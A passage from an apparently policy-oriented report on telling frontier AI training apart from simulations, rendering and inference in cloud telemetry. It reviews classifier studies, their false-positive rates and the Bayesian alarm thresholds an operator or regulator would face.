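In other ensembles, each member is large enough to occupy a whole server. *#COVIDisAirborne* describes simulations of the coronavirus inside an airborne droplet, which ran on ten servers in Oracle's cloud, each with eight Nvidia A100s. The GPUs in each server worked together and achieved 27% of their peak performance. Such a job might pass for a small training run on server readings alone, but the lack of traffic between servers would rule out a frontier run, as it does for a sweep of small models.

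### Does 64-bit arithmetic give a simulation away?

Developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because small errors in individual values hardly affect the result. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, also called double precision or FP64, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps and some equations magnify them. Checking which arithmetic units are busy can therefore help an operator tell simulation from training, but the check is not conclusive.

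Some support for this comes from Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. According to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*, he explained that some scientific customers can't move to newer Nvidia chips such as Blackwell because chip makers have gained speed by reducing the accuracy of the arithmetic. If these customers stay on old chips, the operator can tell from the chip model alone that a frontier run is unlikely.

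How well this works depends on the exact chip. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) lists a 64-bit peak of 40 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's B200 and 1.3 trillion for the B300, though both are Blackwell chips. Garman's remark fits the B300 much better than the B200. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, goes back up to 33 trillion, so an operator can't assume every new AI chip is useless for simulation.

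Heavy use of the 64-bit units is good evidence that a job is not training, since a developer has no reason to train a language model that way. But a job that uses them lightly may still be a simulation. In Frontier-E, the long-range gravity calculation used 64-bit numbers but took only 1.7% of the time. Short-range forces took 79.6%, and the GPUs could calculate these with 32-bit numbers without harming the scientific results. An operator that checked at a random moment would most likely have seen no 64-bit work.

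Mixing number formats can make a simulation several times faster. A Chinese team won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating part of an enzyme that bacteria use to make ammonia. The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) relays the team's figures of 1.456 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in double precision and 5.626 × 10¹⁸ in mixed formats on 20,480 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. At the higher speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about three weeks. The actual calculation was much smaller. Eurasia Review's *Seven Iron Atoms And The Real Test Of Quantum Advantage* (2026) says it took 105 minutes on 1,280 nodes, and that an AI method called QiankunNet did part of the work. Even someone who can read the code would have trouble separating simulation from AI in such a job.

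### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

A chip can also produce 64-bit results without using its 64-bit units. The best-known technique is the Ozaki scheme, which replaces one multiplication of high-precision matrices with several multiplications of lower-precision ones.

The first version cuts the numbers into pieces. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit numbers, one can calculate 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, shift each result to its proper place, and add them up to get 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It needs seven or eight pieces per matrix to match 64-bit accuracy with 8-bit integers. It then multiplies each piece of one matrix by each piece of the other, though it can skip pairs too small to affect the result.

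The second version, Ozaki-II, multiplies numbers using their remainders. For example, dividing 17 by 7, 8 and 9 leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 8, and dividing 23 by the same numbers leaves 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 6, 7 and 40, and dividing these by 7, 8 and 9 respectively leaves 6, 7 and 4. The only number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 with these remainders is 391, which is 17 × 23. Ozaki-II uses 15 or 16 divisors close to 255 and needs only one matrix multiplication for each.

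A customer doesn't have to be an expert to use the scheme, because Nvidia includes it in cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, according to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026). *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes a version that uses 8-bit floating-point units and needs no 64-bit hardware, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the idea to 4-bit units.

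Świrydowicz and colleagues tested Ozaki-II on three chips. The table gives their results for square matrices with 16,384 rows, in trillions of 64-bit operations (or their emulated equivalent) per second.

| Chip | Native 64-bit units | Emulation with 8-bit integers, 16 divisors | Emulation with 8-bit floating point, 12 divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 69 | 124 | Not tested |
| Nvidia B200 | 36 | 131 | 64 |
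| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 64 |

An operator could easily mistake emulation for AI work. On the B200, each emulated operation takes 16 operations on 8-bit integers, so the chip was performing about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ of these per second. That is 47% of its 8-bit peak, a higher share than Meta achieved in training. The 64-bit units would be almost idle, while the matrix units would be as busy as in a frontier run. The use of integers would be a clue, since developers normally train with floating-point numbers, but it would be absent from the floating-point version of the scheme.

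However, few simulations can benefit from emulation, which helps only with multiplying large matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows, emulation with 16 divisors on the B200 was less than a third as fast as the native units. Emulation also needed about three times as much memory for the largest matrices, and it lost accuracy when the values in a matrix differed enormously in size. Of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, ten didn't depend mainly on matrix multiplication. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing.

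All of them work for AMD, which is promoting a new chip with strong 64-bit performance, so they have an interest in a low estimate. They also cite an opposing series of 2026 papers by Matsuoka, which argues that 8-bit emulation can replace 64-bit hardware throughout scientific computing. The two large runs described above fit AMD's view better because neither consists mainly of multiplying large matrices. ICON mainly moves data through memory, and Frontier-E calculates forces between pairs of particles.

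Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic, is a better test for operators than the number format. A 64-bit job on Rubin needs only 1.5 operations per byte to keep the 64-bit units fully busy, compared with about 300 for 16-bit work on an H100. Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate that about 50 of the 131 pieces of code they measured would be limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, which has even less 64-bit capacity. A monitoring tool might therefore report a weather model as "compute-bound", just like training, even though the weather model performs only a few operations per byte.

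### Scientists also train models

An operator cannot confirm that a job is a simulation from the type of machine or the customer's profession. JUPITER, which ran ICON, also trains AI models of the atmosphere. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes one such project, which had access to about 5,200 of JUPITER's nodes, or 20,800 chips. An operator could therefore see a climate simulation and a training run in the same research field, on the same machine and with almost the same number of chips.

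New machines are built for both simulation and AI. Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026, has more than 4,000 MI355X GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), it can perform 3.17 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10¹⁹ in 8-bit. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that the laboratory uses it for simulation, AI training and inference. The TOP500 ranks Microsoft's Eagle, which has H100s, seventh, so companies that rent out computing also have machines suited to both.

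An operator that mistakes a scientific training run for frontier AI training has correctly identified AI training but overestimated its scale. A model that only predicts the weather is unlikely to count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act, and the atmosphere project's models are small, with one having about 2.4 billion parameters. An operator could also miss a frontier training run by exempting an account that has run simulations for years, so it should check individual jobs.

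### Rendering

A film studio renders each frame by calculating how light travels from the lights in a virtual scene to the camera. The usual method, ray tracing, follows millions of light paths and finds where each one hits an object. Each frame, and each tile within a frame, can be calculated independently. A server loads the scene, works on a frame for minutes or hours, writes the image to storage and starts the next frame.

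Rendering is an ensemble job in which servers render separate frames. It can keep thousands of GPUs busy day and night with little internet traffic, and it resembles training in a coarse power log. But the servers finish their frames at different times, so their power dips don't coincide. They also don't exchange gradients or edge values, and they write a steady flow of images instead of large checkpoints.

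The total computation is modest as well. A 100-minute film has 144,000 frames at 24 per second. If each took two hours on an H100, the whole film would need 288,000 chip-hours, which 10,000 chips could complete in 29 hours. That would be at most about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. A studio would render many frames more than once, but it would have to render the entire film about ten times to reach the threshold, even by this upper estimate.

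A studio also has little reason to rent H100s. Nvidia's graphics-oriented data center chips, such as the L40S, have special units that calculate where rays meet objects. The A100 and H100 lack these units, and Google's TPUs aren't graphics processors at all. A GPU's general-purpose cores can do the same calculation more slowly, and IceCube's physicists have run their light simulation, a form of ray tracing, on A100s. For ordinary rendering, though, a studio would be paying for fast matrix units and network links that it could hardly use.

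Rendering is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for frontier training when the operator knows the chip model. Thousands of L40S chips suggest rendering, inference or small training jobs, because these chips lack the fast direct links that large training runs rely on, while thousands of H100s suggest AI or scientific computing. The chip model becomes less informative if studios replace some of their rendering with image-generating AI. That work is inference, though, and an operator would have to distinguish it from training in the same way as for a chatbot.

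## How often classifiers mistake ordinary work for training

Steady power, gradient traffic and large checkpoints each leave some jobs ambiguous. Several research groups have built programs, called classifiers, that weigh many such signs together to identify AI training. The best-documented one wrongly flags about 3% of its recordings of other work, though these come from short runs on small machines. When a researcher tested similar classifiers on an inference job that was not in their training data, the classifiers wrongly flagged from 2.4% to 100% of the recordings.

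### Building a classifier

Researchers first run jobs of known type and record the telemetry. They label each recording "training", "inference" or "other" and cut it into windows, typically of 5 to 60 seconds, so that the classifier can classify a job while it is still running.

They then reduce each window to a list of numbers, called features. Suppose a training job draws 700 watts for three seconds and 400 watts for two, over and over, while an inference job draws a steady 580 watts. Both jobs average 580 watts, but the standard deviation is 147 watts for the training job and close to zero for the inference job, so the standard deviation can separate them and the average can't. Another useful feature is autocorrelation, which measures how well a series of readings matches a copy of itself shifted by some number of seconds. For the training job it is −0.67 at a shift of two seconds and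 1 at a shift of five, which reveals the five-second cycle.

A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of features that go with each label. Most of the studies below use a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varies by more than 10%, and then assigns a label. The window's score is the share of trees that label it "training", and the operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

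Many classifiers work in two stages. One forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference among the windows that the first labeled AI. Rahman and Tajdari give the first forest absolute levels of power and memory, which help distinguish a language model from, say, video processing. They give the second forest only measures of rhythm and variation, because with absolute levels it might learn to associate 700 watts with training and then fail on a chip with a different power limit.

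A classifier's score depends heavily on how researchers test it. If windows from one run are in both the learning set and the test set, the classifier can do well just by recognizing the run. Careful researchers therefore put all windows from a run in the same set. A harder test keeps every run of a particular program, AI model or chip type out of the learning set, which is closer to what an operator faces when a new customer arrives.

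Public work on this problem largely goes back to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), in which Tang, Chen and colleagues released recordings of 3,430 labeled jobs from a university cluster and invited others to beat their results. A random forest given 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors identified which of 26 neural networks a job was training with 93% accuracy. But all the labeled jobs were AI training, so the challenge did not test whether a classifier could tell training from other work.

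An operator that classifies a job as soon as it starts will probably make more mistakes. The 93% result came from the middle minute of each job, and no method did better than about 83% on the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike early on because they all begin by loading and preparing data.

### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari ran the broadest test of telling training from other work. They read nine counters once a second: chip activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Reading these counters doesn't noticeably slow the customer's job. Nvidia's debugging profiler gives more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a job's running time. They calculated 166 features from the counter readings in each time window.

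| Type of run | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image recognition, fine-tuning, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split across chips |
| Training disguised as other work | 421 | Not discussed here |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image recognition, 39 of speech recognition, image generation and the like |
| Scientific computing | 65 | Fourier transforms, particle simulations |
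| Rendering and video processing | 36 | The 3D program Blender, video conversion |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | |
| Idle GPU | 34 | |
| Other non-AI work | 14 | |

The runs add up to 1,404, but the counts of distinct workloads are inconsistent. The paper's text gives 19 non-AI workloads, while a table gives 16. Adding the 93 training and 40 inference workloads makes 152 or 149, but the paper states a total of 162. This doesn't directly affect the error rates, but it makes it harder to judge how varied the non-AI jobs were.

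In the paper's main results, which come from 30-second windows, accuracy is 98.2%, recall (the detection rate for training) is 98.9% and the false-positive rate is 3.06%. The paper's other figures come from different tests, so they are not interchangeable with these.

| What the classifier had not seen before | Result |
|---|---|
| The particular run (26,496 windows from 1,396 runs) | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false-positive rate |
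| The workload (ordinary jobs only) | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| The GPU model | 100% accuracy on eight of the nine models |
| The particular run, after learning from a single GPU model | 95.1 to 100% accuracy, depending on the model |

For the ninth GPU model, the B200, the paper gives 99.8% in a table and 99.4% in the text.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the main test as covering undisguised work, but it must include most of the disguised training, because there were only 983 undisguised runs. Its accuracy and recall therefore reflect both disguised and undisguised training. The false-positive rate is a better measure of performance on undisguised work, since it is calculated only from windows that weren't training, and all the inference and non-AI runs were undisguised. However, the classifier had learned from disguised training, which may have made it more likely to mistake an ordinary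 job for training.

The 3.06% is a share of windows, but an operator flags jobs, and the share of jobs wrongly flagged depends on how the mistakes are spread. Judging from the paper's other figures, the classifier wrongly flagged about 300 to 400 windows. At about 19 windows per run, these could all come from 15 to 20 runs that it got wrong from start to finish, or they could be scattered over hundreds of runs. An operator could filter out scattered mistakes by waiting for several flags in a row, but this would not help a customer whose job always looks like training.

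The evidence conflicts on whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated in certain jobs. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and stayed between 98.2 and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. If most mistakes were brief misreadings, longer windows should have removed them, so this suggests that some jobs are persistently hard to classify. But the paper also reports 100% accuracy on new runs of ordinary workloads after the classifier has learned from all nine GPU models, which is hard to reconcile with a 3.06% false-positive rate on ordinary work. The 100% may count whole runs, in which case the mistakes would be scattered, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

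The average of 97.6% on unfamiliar workloads has the same problem. A classifier that always misclassified two of the about 90 ordinary workloads and always classified the rest correctly would average 97.8%. An operator might therefore find that nearly all customers never trigger a false alarm, while a few trigger one every time they use the service.

Rahman and Tajdari don't report false positives by type of job, so the 3.06% can't be applied to a weather model or a film studio. The samples are also too small for a precise estimate. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on the 36 rendering and video runs, the true error rate for such jobs could be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence). For the 65 scientific runs, the limit would be about 4.5%. These limits assume independent runs, but repeats of the same program on different chips are not fully independent.

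A classifier's accuracy also depends on which chips it learned from. A classifier that learned from one data center GPU model was right more than 90% of the time on another. One that learned from a consumer graphics card was often wrong more than half the time on data center chips. An operator should therefore have the classifier learn from recordings made on the operator's own kinds of hardware, or at least similar ones.

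### Power recordings from a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one signal instead of nine but measured it ten million times as often. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. The probe is meant for an inspector who doesn't trust the operator's own readings. A cloud operator could also use this method, but would need a probe for every chip it wanted to watch.

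The recordings cover 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Of these recordings, 510 are of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. A two-stage random forest chose the right class 96.6% of the time for language models it had not learned from. Always answering "training" would have been right 54.8% of the time.

An accuracy of 96.6% means about 32 mistakes in 930 recordings. That isn't enough information to calculate a false-positive rate for training, because the classifier may have made some of those mistakes by confusing inference with non-AI work, which wouldn't matter to an operator looking for training.

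The non-AI class is also easier to recognize than real customers' jobs would be. It consists of an idle GPU and 24 short calculations, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices. The probe recorded each calculation running in a loop. A real simulation runs dozens of such calculations in sequence, waits for other chips and pauses to save its state, which creates a pattern over time that none of the 24 loops has.

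Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prefill-style inference, with the same batch sizes as in training. This makes the inference class as similar to training as possible, and so harder to distinguish from it than real inference is. The class is also narrower than real inference, because the recordings contain no decode.

In the study, the clearest sign of training was the weight update, which shows up as a brief dip in power. Every training recording deliberately included at least one complete update. A full cycle took only about 1.2 seconds for the larger models tested. At the scale of Llama 3 405B, a step takes about six seconds, so a five-second recording would often miss part or all of the update. The recording length that worked for small models is therefore too short for large ones, though this would mainly cause missed training runs, not false alarms.

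### The same classifiers on another inference job

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. He used the same type of GPU from the same hosting company as they had, and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The table shows how four classifiers handled about 14 minutes of ordinary prefill, split into 170 windows.

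| Classifier | What it had learned from | Prefill flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, standard version | Their ordinary recordings | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, version for disguised jobs | Their ordinary and disguised recordings | 100% |
| Kimpson's copy of their design | 300 new recordings on his GPU | 100% |
| Kimpson's own classifier | His own recordings, including this prefill job | 4% |

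Two of the classifiers flagged every window of the undisguised prefill job, even though Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings consisted entirely of prefill-style work. The two versions of their classifier differ only in whether they also learned from disguised training. An operator that wants to catch customers who hide their training would naturally choose the version that did, and it would have flagged this honest customer the whole time.

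The 4% is probably too optimistic, because the classifier had learned from the same job. Kimpson's own classifier flagged 1.5% of windows in decode recordings from a later day, which it had not learned from.

Kimpson also tested a rule that raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows are flagged. Under this rule, his classifier raised three alarms in 28 minutes of ordinary decode, none in more than eight hours on an idle chip, and none in 57 minutes of non-AI work. He calculates a rate of 6.3 alarms per hour for decode, with an upper limit of about 16, but three alarms are too few for a reliable estimate. They do show that mistakes can cluster closely enough to trigger an alarm under a simple repetition rule.

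This small experiment used one GPU and a model far below commercial size. Kimpson's equipment also sampled at a lower rate than Gargiulo and Kulp's and filtered the samples differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. But an operator would face similar differences if it bought a finished classifier and used it on its own machines. The operator should first measure false positives on its own customers' ordinary jobs, because neither a classifier's design nor its published accuracy predicts them well.

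An alternative is to learn only from recordings of a customer's declared work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson's version flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. It flagged all prefill when he left prefill out of the recordings it learned from, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work, which nobody had declared. The results also depend on when the operator makes the recordings. After learning from about four minutes of one decode run, a similar check flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. The method suits a customer whose work stays the same from week to week much better than a research group that changes its programs daily.

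### Looking for the rhythm of a whole data center

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for such a meter. It searches five minutes of readings for a rhythm of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second and follows the rhythm if it drifts. With its threshold set to falsely flag 1% of recordings in which inference was the main job, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

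The 1% is therefore a figure the researchers chose, not one they measured in real data centers. All the recordings were simulated, and the researchers' own model of inference power was deliberately noisy but had no regular cycle. They also say that the detector responds to a periodic schedule rather than to training itself, so other jobs with a similar cycle will set it off. A simulation that exchanges data about once a second could be such a job.

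The detector's frequency range would also need adjusting for some large runs. Six-second steps repeat about 0.17 times per second, which is below the range the detector searches, though faster overtones might fall within it. The detector needs at least two meter readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a log like Meta's is too slow.

The simulated data center included smaller training jobs in the background, and the detector could ignore them. But each small job used only about 1% of the AI power on the meter, while the main job used 90%, so the simulation didn't test whether the detector can distinguish frontier training from smaller training. If a small company rented an entire small data center for one modest training run, that run would be the main job on its meter and would look just like the frontier run in the simulation.

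### Timing and memory probes

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) gave a GPU small computing puzzles and timed the answers, a more active approach for cases in which nobody can trust the chip's own counters. The answers come later if another job is using the same parts of the chip. On a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, a language model with 7 billion parameters delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion did.

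Another test checked memory use by placing a 60-gigabyte block of random data on an H100 and requesting calculations on it at unpredictable times. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters left too little GPU memory for the whole block, so the delay revealed that the model was loaded.

These probes can show that a chip is busy or that something large occupies its memory. The experiments with language models all used inference. Monfared and colleagues did not try to separate inference from training, and they say they have not quantified false positives or false negatives. A big simulation would presumably cause similar delays. The timing puzzles also slow down customers' work, and the memory test takes up most of an H100's 80 gigabytes.

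### Which look-alikes the tests cover

The tests above include inference, simulation and rendering, but most of these workloads are much smaller than the jobs an operator would need to distinguish from frontier training.

| Look-alike | Closest test on real chips | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot fleet | Rahman and Tajdari's 264 language model runs; Kimpson's decode | Serving many users at once, with many replicas |
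| Synthetic data generation | The same inference runs | Full batches for days on many servers |
| Large simulation | Rahman and Tajdari's 65 scientific runs | One job spread over many servers |
| Rendering | Rahman and Tajdari's 36 rendering and video runs | Thousands of frames on a large cluster |
| Hyperparameter sweep or other small training | Counts as training in every test | Telling it apart from frontier training |

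Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged less than three minutes. They say they left out several kinds of work, including serving many users, data processing and predictive analytics. The omission of data processing matters because companies use large clusters to clean and sort data, including data for AI training.

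It is unclear whether error rates would rise or fall on larger jobs. A cluster's synchronized pauses and the traffic between its servers provide extra evidence. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because its chips have to communicate so much, but they did not test this across servers.

The operator could also combine readings from thousands of chips in the same job and go by the majority result, but these chips run the same program, so their errors are not independent. If each chip had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, a majority of even 100 chips would almost never be falsely flagged. Because the errors are related, a company that reserves 1,000 chips for prefill could get 1,000 false flags at once from a classifier like the two that flagged every window of Kimpson's prefill job. The 286-configuration test, in which prefill overlapped with training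 in arithmetic intensity, also suggests this weakness.

Rollouts, which are a form of inference, can take up most of a reinforcement learning job, so a classifier can label every window correctly and still miss that the job is training. An operator would have to decide how many training windows make a training job. If it set the number low to catch reinforcement learning, a few misclassified windows would flag an inference customer.

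None of the tests on real chips required the classifier to estimate a job's size. Rahman and Tajdari count a detection as correct whether the job is training a small image recognition network or a language model with 70 billion parameters. An operator looking for frontier runs would have to estimate size separately, for example from the number of connected chips and the length of the rental. Otherwise, even a perfect classifier of this kind would raise many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 large jobs, it would correctly label all 400 training jobs, but 380 of them would be too small to count as frontier training.

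## How rare frontier runs are, and where to set the alarm

At a false-positive rate of 3%, nearly every flag is right if half of an operator's large jobs are frontier runs, but nearly every flag is wrong if only one in a thousand is. The real share is probably closer to one in a thousand, though the evidence on the number of frontier runs is much better than the evidence on the number of large jobs.

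### Counting the runs

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only two exceed 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI calls the Claude figure speculative. Another 22 models are probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put some models on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

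Two forecasts extend the count. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project the world's total AI computing, assume that 30 to 40% of it goes to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models per year. The table gives cumulative totals, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and Epoch AI's low and high scenarios in brackets.

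| Date | Source | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI's list | 33, with 22 more not ruled out | 2 |
| End of 2026 | Kumar and Manning | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI's forecast | | About 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| 2030 | Epoch AI's forecast | | 235 (61–528) |

The two forecasts agree well for the turn of 2027, but this is weaker support than it looks because both rely on Epoch AI's database. Kumar and Manning also checked their model against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within their 90% intervals, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

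The real numbers could be lower if developers keep putting much of their computing into experiments instead of very large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this pattern. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok-3. Larger runs may exist, since developers have become more secretive about training.

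For an operator, the number of new runs per year matters more than the running total. The yearly increase in Kumar and Manning's median totals suggests about 32 new models above 10²⁵ in 2026 and 17 above 10²⁶. These figures count only released models, so they leave out failed runs and models that developers keep to themselves. They also include models that companies such as Google train in their own data centers, without an outside operator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly says that only a few companies can train frontier models, once or twice a year each.

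The number of large cloud jobs is much harder to estimate, because operators don't seem to publish it. The size of customers' fleets gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If OpenAI divided this into month-long jobs of 1,000 chips each, it would run about 20,000 jobs a year. The calculations below assume that one big operator hosts 10,000 large jobs a year and that 10 of them are frontier runs. Ten is probably an overestimate for a single operator if the threshold for a frontier run is 10²⁶ FLOP.

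### What share of the flags is right

Bayes' rule combines the share of frontier runs among all jobs, p, with the classifier's detection rate, d, and its false-positive rate, f:

Precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were frontier runs, it would flag about 10 frontier runs (0.989 × 10) and about 306 other jobs (0.0306 × 9,990). Only about 3% of the 316 flagged jobs would be frontier runs.

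Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39% for the same classifier. Their figure is higher because 867 of their 1,404 runs were training, a far larger share than an operator would see. An operator that assumed 97% of its own flags were correct would be wrong about nearly all of them.

Filtering jobs by size first makes the classifier much more precise. Suppose the operator uses billing records to exclude every customer whose chips couldn't have performed enough operations for a frontier run, and this leaves 100 jobs, including all 10 frontier runs. The classifier would flag about 10 frontier runs and only 0.0306 × 90, or about 3, of the other jobs, so its precision would be about 78%.

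Among all 10,000 jobs, the odds that a given job is a frontier run are 1 to 999. The filter raises them to 1 to 9, a factor of 111. A flag from the classifier then multiplies the odds by 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. Filtering on billing records, which the operator already has, therefore raises the odds more than the classifier does.

The next table varies the false-positive rate and keeps the detection rate at 98.9%.

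| False-positive rate | Precision, 10 runs in 10,000 jobs | Precision, 10 runs in 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 92% |
| 3.06% | 3% | 78% |
| 10% | 1% | 52% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 27% |

Without the filter, half the flags would be wrong even at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Catching every frontier run would raise precision only from 3.1% to 3.2%.

The 78% is optimistic. Both error rates come from short runs on small machines, and the filter may miss a frontier run that a customer has split between two operators. The biggest problem is that the classifier is designed to detect training of any size, while the calculation treats every job other than a frontier run as non-training.

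Suppose instead that 36 of the 90 other jobs are smaller training jobs, such as sweeps and fine-tuning platforms whose accounts are large enough to pass the filter. The classifier would flag essentially all 36, along with 2 of the 54 jobs that aren't training, and precision would fall to 21%. Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from other work would reach only 22%.

The operator would gain much more by measuring the size of each run, for example from the largest group of chips that exchange gradients. If this ruled out nine in ten of the smaller training jobs and none of the frontier runs, precision would rise to about two thirds.

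### Measuring the same job again

A day has 2,880 half-minute windows. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a job that isn't training would be wrongly flagged about 88 times a day. If an operator raised an alarm at the first flag and the errors were independent, half of these jobs would trigger an alarm within about 11 minutes, and 98% within an hour.

Averaging solves this problem as long as the errors are random. An honest customer's daily number of wrong flags would normally stay within about 20 of the expected 88, while a training job would produce around 2,850 flags. The operator could set the alarm to go off when half of the day's windows are flagged, and would practically never accuse an honest customer.

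Averaging over a day doesn't solve the problem for a workload that always resembles training. Suppose 2% of the other jobs trigger a flag in every window, and the remaining 98% do so in about 1.1% of windows. The average flag rate is still 3.06%. A day of averaging would clear the second group, but the operator would still wrongly flag the first, about 200 of the 9,990 jobs. Precision would rise only from 3% to about 5%.

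The published results don't show which kind of error dominates. Either way, neighboring windows in Rahman and Tajdari's tests aren't fully independent, because each 30-second window started 15 seconds after the last and shared half its readings with it.

An operator that treated repeated flags as independent could become overconfident. Each flag would multiply the odds by 32, so three flags would turn odds of 1 to 999 into about 34 to 1, or a probability of 97%. But if the customer's job looks like training all the time, the second and third flags were certain to follow the first and add no information. A different kind of measurement is more useful than another window of the same one. Checkpoint sizes and traffic between servers can also mislead, but probably not for the same jobs that a classifier based on power and memory readings gets wrong.

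### When a flag is worth raising

The operator must also decide how sure it needs to be before raising an alarm. Let p now be the probability that a job is frontier training, given the operator's measurements. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, each relative to making the correct decision.

If the operator flags the job, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when:

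p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs $20,000 and a miss costs $1 million (both figures are invented). The operator should then flag any job with more than about a 2% chance (20,000 / 1,020,000) of being a frontier run. The flags with 3% precision are above that threshold, so at these costs they are worth raising even though most are wrong. The 306 false alarms cost $6.1 million, but the correct flags avoid $9.9 million in misses.

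A regulator would count the public harm from a dangerous model that nobody checked, so it may well consider a miss 50 times worse than a false alarm, as in this example. An operator may lose a customer over a false alarm, while a miss may cost it little unless the law punishes operators for failing to report. If a false alarm and a miss each cost the operator $200,000, its alarm point is 50%.

| Situation after a flag | Probability of frontier training | Regulator, alarm point 2% | Operator, alarm point 50% |
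|---|---|---|---|
| No size filter, no smaller training | 3% | Flag | Don't flag |
| Size filter, with 36 smaller training jobs | 21% | Flag | Don't flag |
| Size filter, no smaller training | 78% | Flag | Flag |

Rahman and Tajdari expect the same disagreement. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud operator would want to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A legislator could bring their alarm points closer together by making misses more expensive for operators. In this example, the operator would not choose the regulator's alarm point until a miss cost it $10 million. Making false alarms cheaper would have the same effect, since only the ratio of the two costs matters.

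The rule assumes that someone can follow up every flag. A regulator with a small staff may have to start with the most likely cases and ignore some that the rule would flag.

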